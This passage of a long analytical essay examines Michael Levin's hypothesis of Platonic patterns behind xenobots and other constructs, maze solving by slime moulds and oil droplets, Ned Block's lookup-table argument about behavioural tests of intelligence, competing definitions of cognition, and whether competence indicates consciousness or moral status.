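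The physicist Sara Walker, a former collaborator of Levin's, gave Quanta an evolutionary explanation, which Antipov (2026) summarises in the Russian news article *Разум существует за пределами материи. Биолог выдвинул гипотезу, бросающую вызов современной науке*. In unusual conditions, cells may reactivate genes inherited from the distant ancestors of modern animals, and new combinations of active genes could give the cells properties that nobody has seen before. Unexpected behaviour in programs does not require a non-physical explanation either, because simple instructions can have unexpected results when a computer repeats them many times in changing conditions.

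Walker's idea about genes could be tested in xenobots. Levin says they switch on genes in new ways, and he wants to know why. Researchers could find out how old those genes are, block the ancient ones and see which abilities disappear. If the abilities remained, that would be evidence against her explanation.

Levin argues that a history of selection cannot adequately explain new forms such as xenobots. He also denies that he took up the idea only because of them, saying he has been thinking about the limits of physicalism for more than 40 years. A purely biological explanation of xenobots would therefore not refute his view, but this also means that his view depends mainly on the argument from mathematics.

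In *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) praised Levin's earlier research on left-right differences in animals but wrote, on the basis of the Quanta article, that Levin had "apparently jumped the rails". Coyne took the hypothesis to mean that biological phenomena do not result from natural processes or evolution. This overstates Levin's claim, which is that evolution exploits the patterns rather than being replaced by them. For example, he thinks that when evolution produced ion channels that open and close with voltage, it got something like a transistor, along with useful mathematical properties that it did not have to evolve separately.

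Coyne's other objection, that nobody has said how the Platonic realm operates, is harder to answer because Levin describes some of his patterns as active. He could reply that nobody asks how prime numbers operate on cicadas, but that is because prime numbers don't have to do anything.

### What could tell the explanations apart?

The physical explanations do not compete with one another. A xenobot's cells supply the cilia, the arrangement of the cilia determines its path, and it may take a simulation to find out what that path will be. Each part of this account could fail a test:

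| Explanation | Why a xenobot swims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited abilities | Its cells grow cilia, as they would on a frog | Abilities that survive the loss of the genes and structures thought to produce them |
| Weak emergence | Many small pushes combine in a way that only a simulation can work out | An accurate simulation of every part that behaves differently from the real xenobot |
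| Mathematical consequence | Geometry and mechanics fix the path for a given arrangement of cilia | Correct measurements and a correct calculation that predict the wrong path |
| Platonic space | The body gives a pattern of behaviour a way into the physical world | Hard to say |

Suppose researchers remove the cilia and the xenobot stops swimming. Levin could say they have damaged the interface, just as smashing a radio stops the music without showing that the music originated in the radio. But there is separate evidence for radio stations, because many radios play the same programme at once and all stop when the station goes off the air.

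Something comparable is at least imaginable for xenobots. If they can learn, and if the patterns behind them can change, training one group might change how another behaves. Researchers could train some xenobots and test others built the same way but kept entirely apart. If the untrained ones learned faster than usual, and researchers could rule out shared fluids, batch differences and their own expectations as explanations, this would seriously challenge the physical accounts. But Levin's hypothesis does not clearly predict this effect, so a negative result would be only weak evidence against it.

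No such test is possible in the Game of Life. The rules determine each of the R-pentomino's 1,103 steps from the one before, and anyone can check that every cell follows them. Levin thinks patterns can enter even deterministic algorithms, but he doesn't claim that they break the rules. His hypothesis therefore predicts the same cells at every step as the rules alone do, so no observation of the grid can favour it.

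His research programme consists mainly of building new constructs and recording which behaviours appear in each, to map the space of patterns. He also wants to measure how much builders get beyond what they put in, and whether the space is dense or sparse. Researchers could test the map by using the results from 50 constructs to predict what 20 new ones will do, then comparing these predictions with others based only on the cells' genes and mechanics.

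Even a very successful map would not show that the patterns come from outside the physical world. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used the order in his periodic table to predict undiscovered elements, including gallium. Chemists later traced that order to the arrangement of electrons in atoms. Properties of cells might likewise explain any order found among xenobot behaviours.

The experiments do not depend on Levin's metaphysics, since two-headed worms produce two-headed worms and anthrobots swim whether or not Platonic space exists. Levin's best defence is that his ideas are now "able to drive new research programs". They may well lead him to build things that nobody else would, but other laboratories could build and test the same constructs without sharing his beliefs. The philosopher Matthew Segall was co-editing the anthology in which an early version of Levin's paper was to appear. In Footnotes2Plato's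 *Goals go all the way down* (2025), he warns that data "do not simply speak for themselves" and that nobody can tell from them alone which philosophical theory is right. His warning also applies to physicalists, because experiments that would turn out the same without Platonic space do not disprove it.

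## Whether passing behavioural tests shows cognition

Researchers can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether doing it takes any intelligence. For example, a living cell and a drop of oil have each passed a maze test in separate experiments.

*Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (Nakagaki et al., 2000) found that the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell, can connect two pieces of food by the shortest path through a maze. In Scientific American's popular account, *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*, the slime mould starts at one end and explores until it finds the food. But *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding by true slime mold* (Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki, 2007) describes it as filling the whole maze at the start, then withdrawing from the dead ends and longer routes until one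 tube is left.

Fluid streams through the tubes between the two pieces of food. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen, and the others shrink. Let D be how easily fluid passes through a tube, L the tube's length and P the difference in pressure between its ends. In the simplest version of the model, the flow Q and the change in D are

Q = D × P/L

dD/dt = Q − D

D therefore grows at a relative rate of P/L − 1. Two tubes that join the same two points have the same P, so the shorter one has the higher rate. If the lengths are 10 and 12 and both tubes start equally wide, the shorter one carries 55% of the flow at first. Its share keeps rising until the longer tube disappears, although no part of the cell has compared the two routes.

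The result depends on how strongly the tubes respond to flow. Tero and colleagues replaced Q in the second equation with Q raised to a power. With a power of 1.2, a longer route could survive if the shorter one started with about half the usual D. With a power of 0.9, all four routes through the maze survived. The researchers had no measurements precise enough to determine which power fits real tubes.

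Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010), in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, got a similar result with oil droplets. The chemistry blog post *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010) describes a maze of channels one millimetre wide, filled with an alkaline solution. The researchers put a gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at one opening and a drop of mineral oil mixed with a weaker acid at another. Acid spread from the gel through the channels. According to the American Chemical Society's *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010), the difference in acidity created flows that pushed the droplet towards the exit. The acid reaches each junction fastest along the shortest route, so a droplet that follows the steepest change in acidity takes that route. A picture caption in *Oil Drop Navigates Complex Maze* (2011) describes a droplet that went off course twice, returned to it and found the shortest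 path.

Popular Science's *Droplet Of Oil Navigates a Maze As Well As a Lab Rat* called mazes the basic laboratory test for intelligence and announced that oil droplets could now pass it. Either the droplet has some intelligence or passing the test doesn't require any. In both cases, solving the maze gives no reason to credit the slime mould with anything that the droplet lacks. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why:

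odds after the test = odds before × (chance of passing with the ability ÷ chance of passing without it)

If things without the ability usually pass the test too, passing it hardly changes the odds that something has the ability. Other tests can still distinguish a slime mould from a droplet. A slime mould crosses a bitter bridge more readily after several days' practice, and a droplet would have to show some comparable effect of experience to match it.

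### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that harder tests would not solve the problem. His example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Nobody can type more than a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who write down a sensible reply to everything the judge could type at every point, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then does the following:

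1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints the next sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A, B and C, and prints the sentence after those.

The machine would pass, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we can't judge his own ability from his moves. Block thinks a robot could work from a table too, if its senses could deliver only a finite number of different signals.

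Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. This directly challenges Zhang and colleagues, who define intelligence by what an outside observer can check. Block's view need not favour brains, though, because he rules out only one kind of process. He says that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently.

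Chess has something like Block's table. Programmers have worked out and stored the result of every position with up to seven pieces, so a program can play these endings perfectly by looking up its moves. The planarian that grows a barium-resistant head might also be using a stored response. The intelligence behind Block's machine comes from its programmers, but natural selection has no intelligence, so if the worm's response is stored, neither the worm nor anyone else worked out the solution.

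### Size, generalisation and internal organisation

Block estimated that an hour-long test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is fair, but an experimenter wants to know what a result means in the actual world.

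The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation such a machine could manage using a lookup table. A conversation that carries b bits of information is one of 2ᵇ possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the size of the table. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) estimates that the universe could store fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits even if it were packed as densely as physics allows. A table would reach that size after about 670 bits of conversation, or roughly 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) adds that signals must cross the machine in time for it to reply, which cuts the limit to 27 seconds, or to 18 with a stricter bound on storage.

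Size is much less of an obstacle to a lookup table in the tests that researchers give to cells. Suppose a conditioning experiment has 20 trials, and in each the experimenter gives the neutral stimulus, the unconditioned stimulus, both or neither. A table with a yes-or-no response for every possible history would need about 1.5 trillion one-bit entries. That would fit on a laptop but not in a human cell's DNA, because the genome's three billion letters hold only about six billion bits. A cell that responded correctly throughout would therefore need something more compact than a table in its DNA.

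Another reply to Block, from Shieber, points out that although passing one test doesn't prove a general ability, passing a test of randomly chosen questions can come very close. If a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions sensibly, its chance of answering more than three-quarters of a random sample sensibly is at most about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The gene network surveys instead counted a network as passing if a single choice of nodes succeeded, which is the opposite of random sampling.

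Cell-view bubble sort can sort a hundred different numbers from any of about 10¹⁵⁸ starting orders. No table could hold that many answers, yet the whole procedure is a rule for swapping neighbours. Ruling out memorisation therefore doesn't show intelligence, because a very simple rule may be enough to generalise this well.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), describes the reply that appeals to internal organisation. To explain how a compact program could hold a long conversation, we would probably have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons. A lookup table needs none of these abilities because it can be enormous. Aaronson finds the argument very interesting but does not base any conclusion about sentience on it.

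Block answers that a limit on size is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds such a limit has already conceded his point. He also imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. The computer could do this for years without growing, and he doubts that it would be intelligent. This example is less convincing than the table, because the simulated brain would have all the organisation of a real one.

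McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether even Block's lookup table is obviously mindless. Programmers often speed up a program by storing results it would otherwise calculate. A series of such changes could turn a program that really modelled a mind into Block's table, without anyone inventing the replies. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program. But a printed multiplication table does no arithmetic, even though arithmetic was used to produce it. Likewise, the thinking might have happened while the programmers' computers were filling in Block's table.

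Anything that passes a test of conversation may have to be either an impossibly large lookup table or something like a mind. But a single inhibitor can produce habituation, and nobody would say that an inhibitor reasons. The reply from internal organisation therefore works only for tests that no simple mechanism can pass.

### What makes a process cognitive

Philosophers have proposed several conditions for cognition, and they lead to different verdicts on the systems in dispute. Fred Adams requires representation. As Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise his 2018 paper, a cognitive system has internal states that meet three conditions:

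- they are about something;
- they can present the same thing in different ways, as a person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing it of the evening star, though both are Venus;
- they can be wrong.

Pamela Lyon, who coined the term "basal cognition", defines cognition as the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with its surroundings, values them and deals with them productively in order to survive, thrive and reproduce. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno also begin with living things, but in 2006 they argued that cognition needs a nervous system whose patterns of activity preserve one another, in addition to the chemistry that keeps the body going. Levin thinks cognition comes in degrees and attributes it wherever the tools of behavioural science help an observer predict and control a system.

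Applied to three of the disputed cases, the definitions seem to give these answers:

| Whose definition | Single cell | Gene network model | Self-sorting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | No | No | No |
| Barandiaran and Moreno | No | No | No |
| Lyon | Yes | No | No |
| Levin | To some degree | To a smaller degree | Very little, if any |

Adams's case against cognition in cells is partly empirical. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report in *Are plants cognitive?* that he thinks plants and bacteria respond to the here and now in an inflexible, hardwired way. Adams has also compared plants to garage doors, according to Segundo-Ortin's *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition*. His view is wrong as a general claim about life without brains. *Stentor* largely stops responding to repeated taps, whereas a garage door responds to the sixtieth press of the button as it did to the first. Scientific American also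 describes touch-me-not plants that learned to ignore harmless jostling and still ignored it a month later.

His three conditions are harder to meet. When *Stentor* contracts at a harmless tap, we could say that it has mistaken the tap for a threat, or just that taps make it contract. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with the planarian, whose voltage pattern can specify two heads while the worm still has one. They say that cells can also misread such patterns and grow the wrong structure. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room also has a state that differs from present conditions, and a faulty one heats the room to the wrong temperature. The planarian example also does not show that the worm can present one thing to itself in two ways.

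People supply the meanings in both the gene network model and the list being sorted. A researcher decides that one node stands for the bell, and a programmer decides that 7 belongs after 6. Adams and Kenneth Aizawa had earlier required that mental content not depend on meanings people assign.

Lyon's definition fits cells better than it fits models of gene networks or lists of numbers, because a cell needs food to survive, while the models and lists have no needs. But the real gene network inside a living cell may be one of the mechanisms by which the cell meets its needs. On this view, the network would contribute to cognition without being a cognitive system itself.

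The list could count as having any cognition only by Levin's criterion, and it may not meet even that. Counting inversions already predicts bubble sort's swaps, and nobody has shown that describing the sorting in terms of patience or hidden motivation predicts anything more. The case for gene networks is stronger. If doctors could train a patient's cells to respond to a harmless drug, conditioning would be a useful way to control the cells, even if the memory turned out to be a chemical switch.

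The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to applying cognitive terms so freely. Chis-Ciure and Levin report her argument that cognitive functions evolved together with the particular structures that carry them out, so biologists can't simply transfer the terms from one branch of life to another. They reply that applying such a term to a system is a claim about which methods work on it, and that observers may use different methods. This avoids Figdor's objection but weakens the claim, because if "this cell remembers" means only that memory experiments are useful on the cell, someone who denies that cells have minds can agree.

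### Moved goalposts and stretched words

Supporters of basal cognition suspect that critics will change the standard whenever a brainless system meets it. Lyon told Scientific American that insisting human intelligence is special is another doomed form of exceptionalism, like putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. Chis-Ciure and Levin object to definitions that restrict cognition to "Whatever brains do here on Earth".

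The suspicion has some basis. Donald Jensen judged what a paramecium could learn partly by how limited he thought paramecia were, and experts accepted a failed replication of Jennings's work, though the replication had used the wrong species. But critics are sometimes right to change a test. Once an oil droplet has solved a maze, it makes sense to ask for more than maze-solving as evidence of cognition. NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000) reported that slime-mould experts thought the original result far from remarkable, so not all the doubters were outsiders defending the human mind.

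A fair change to the test for cognition must apply to every subject. If a critic says that conditioning in a cell doesn't count because a simple circuit could produce it, then conditioning in a dog can't count either. The critic can still credit the dog with cognition on other grounds, such as its ability to take a detour it has never tried.

Adams makes the opposite charge, also with some basis, that supporters equivocate on words like "learning" and "decision-making". *Tactic, reactive, and functional droplets outside of equilibrium* (2016), a review of droplet research, puts "intelligent" in quotation marks when it mentions mazes, but Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "decision-making" without them in their title, *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*. Chis-Ciure and Levin openly ask for "plasticity in our conventional definitions of cognition",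 but if people loosen a definition until cells satisfy it, they haven't discovered anything about cells.

One way to judge whether a word has been stretched too far is to check what else it leads us to expect. If a dog has learned to salivate at a metronome, we expect the response to fade when food stops coming and the dog to be able to learn about other sounds too. In Biswas and colleagues' models, learning a second association erased both it and the first. Calling this "associative memory" is acceptable as long as nobody assumes the models share the other features of a dog's learning.

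Chis-Ciure and Levin also quote Lars Chittka, who studies bees, on how hard it is to separate simple association from rule learning. The circuits that handle simple association can also learn rules such as responding to either of two signals but not to both together. This is good evidence against a sharp boundary within nervous systems, but it doesn't show that a cell capable of simple association could learn such a rule. Researchers could test that by trying to teach a cell one.

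Levin's side has the stronger argument when a critic rejects a result without saying what would count as evidence of cognition, but not when supporters describe a result in richer terms than the test can justify. Part of the dispute is about what cognition means. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, notes that researchers still don't agree on this after decades of cognitive science. He suggests that treating plants as cognitive may be most useful for guiding research on particular abilities. Researchers can find out whether and how a cell forms an association without first agreeing on whether to call it cognition.

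### Consciousness and moral status

Competence might matter morally if it were a sign of feeling. In the abstract of *Ingressing Minds*, Levin writes of a coming "immense diversity of morally important beings". Chis-Ciure and Levin are more cautious and make no claim about consciousness. But they argue that we judge other people to be conscious from their behaviour and from what happens in their brains, and that most, perhaps all, of those brain mechanisms and patterns of activity also occur elsewhere in the body. The rest of the body can't tell us about any experiences because it has no access to language. So to whatever extent consciousness goes with these features, they argue, we should take seriously the possibility that it occurs outside brains.

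The argument is valid, but the words "to whatever extent" leave the main question open. Many of the same mechanisms keep working in the brain during dreamless sleep, so their presence alone can't reliably indicate experience. Scientific American reports that anaesthetic gas stops plants' electrical activity and makes them unresponsive, "as if unconscious". The gas may act on similar parts of plant and animal cells, but stopping a process doesn't show that it involved any feeling.

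Some philosophers infer consciousness from competence. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that what happens between a brain's inputs and outputs does not affect whether it has a mind. On his view, an artificial brain with the same inputs and outputs as yours would have the same thoughts and, by a law of nature, the same experiences. He accepts this even for a version of Block's lookup table that controls a human body.

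For consciousness, he adapts an argument from David Chalmers. Suppose a surgeon installs a silicon copy of part of your brain, with a switch that transfers control between the copy and the original. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth might make red things look blue and then red again. Yet you would behave as before and never mention the change. Chalmers found it hard to believe that anyone could fail to notice such a change, and concluded that the experiences would be the same.

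Pelczar's argument about artificial brains concerns systems that match a conscious person. A cell's inputs and outputs are nothing like a person's, and a sorting list's resemble them even less. So someone can accept everything Pelczar says about artificial brains and still have no reason to think that the single-celled *Stentor* feels a tap.

Block doesn't infer sentience from behaviour, even in systems that talk like people. Pelczar quotes Block's 2022 response to an engineer who believed that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient. Block pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient work mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and said it would be foolish to assume that this doesn't matter. His caution is reasonable, but those systems also have many other features in common, and we don't know which are necessary for sentience.

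Many ethicists hold that a being matters morally for its own sake if things can go well or badly for it, most clearly if it can suffer. Having a goal in the minimal sense doesn't show that things can go well or badly for a system. Bubble sort tends towards an ordered list, but there is no reason to think staying unsorted is bad for the list. A cell at least has something at stake under Lyon's definition, since it can live or die. But the same is true of the skin cells that people wash off every day, and most people would want some evidence that those cells feel before counting their loss as a harm.

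Levin's point about false negatives is strongest when applied to suffering, because wrongly denying that something can suffer could do great harm. Even a small probability of suffering can matter. If each run of a sorting program had a one-in-a-million chance of involving pain, a computer that sorted a million lists a second would produce one painful run a second on average. But nobody has any evidence for that figure, or for one a billion times smaller. Even if a sort did involve pain, nobody could say whether it would be kinder to finish it or stop it.
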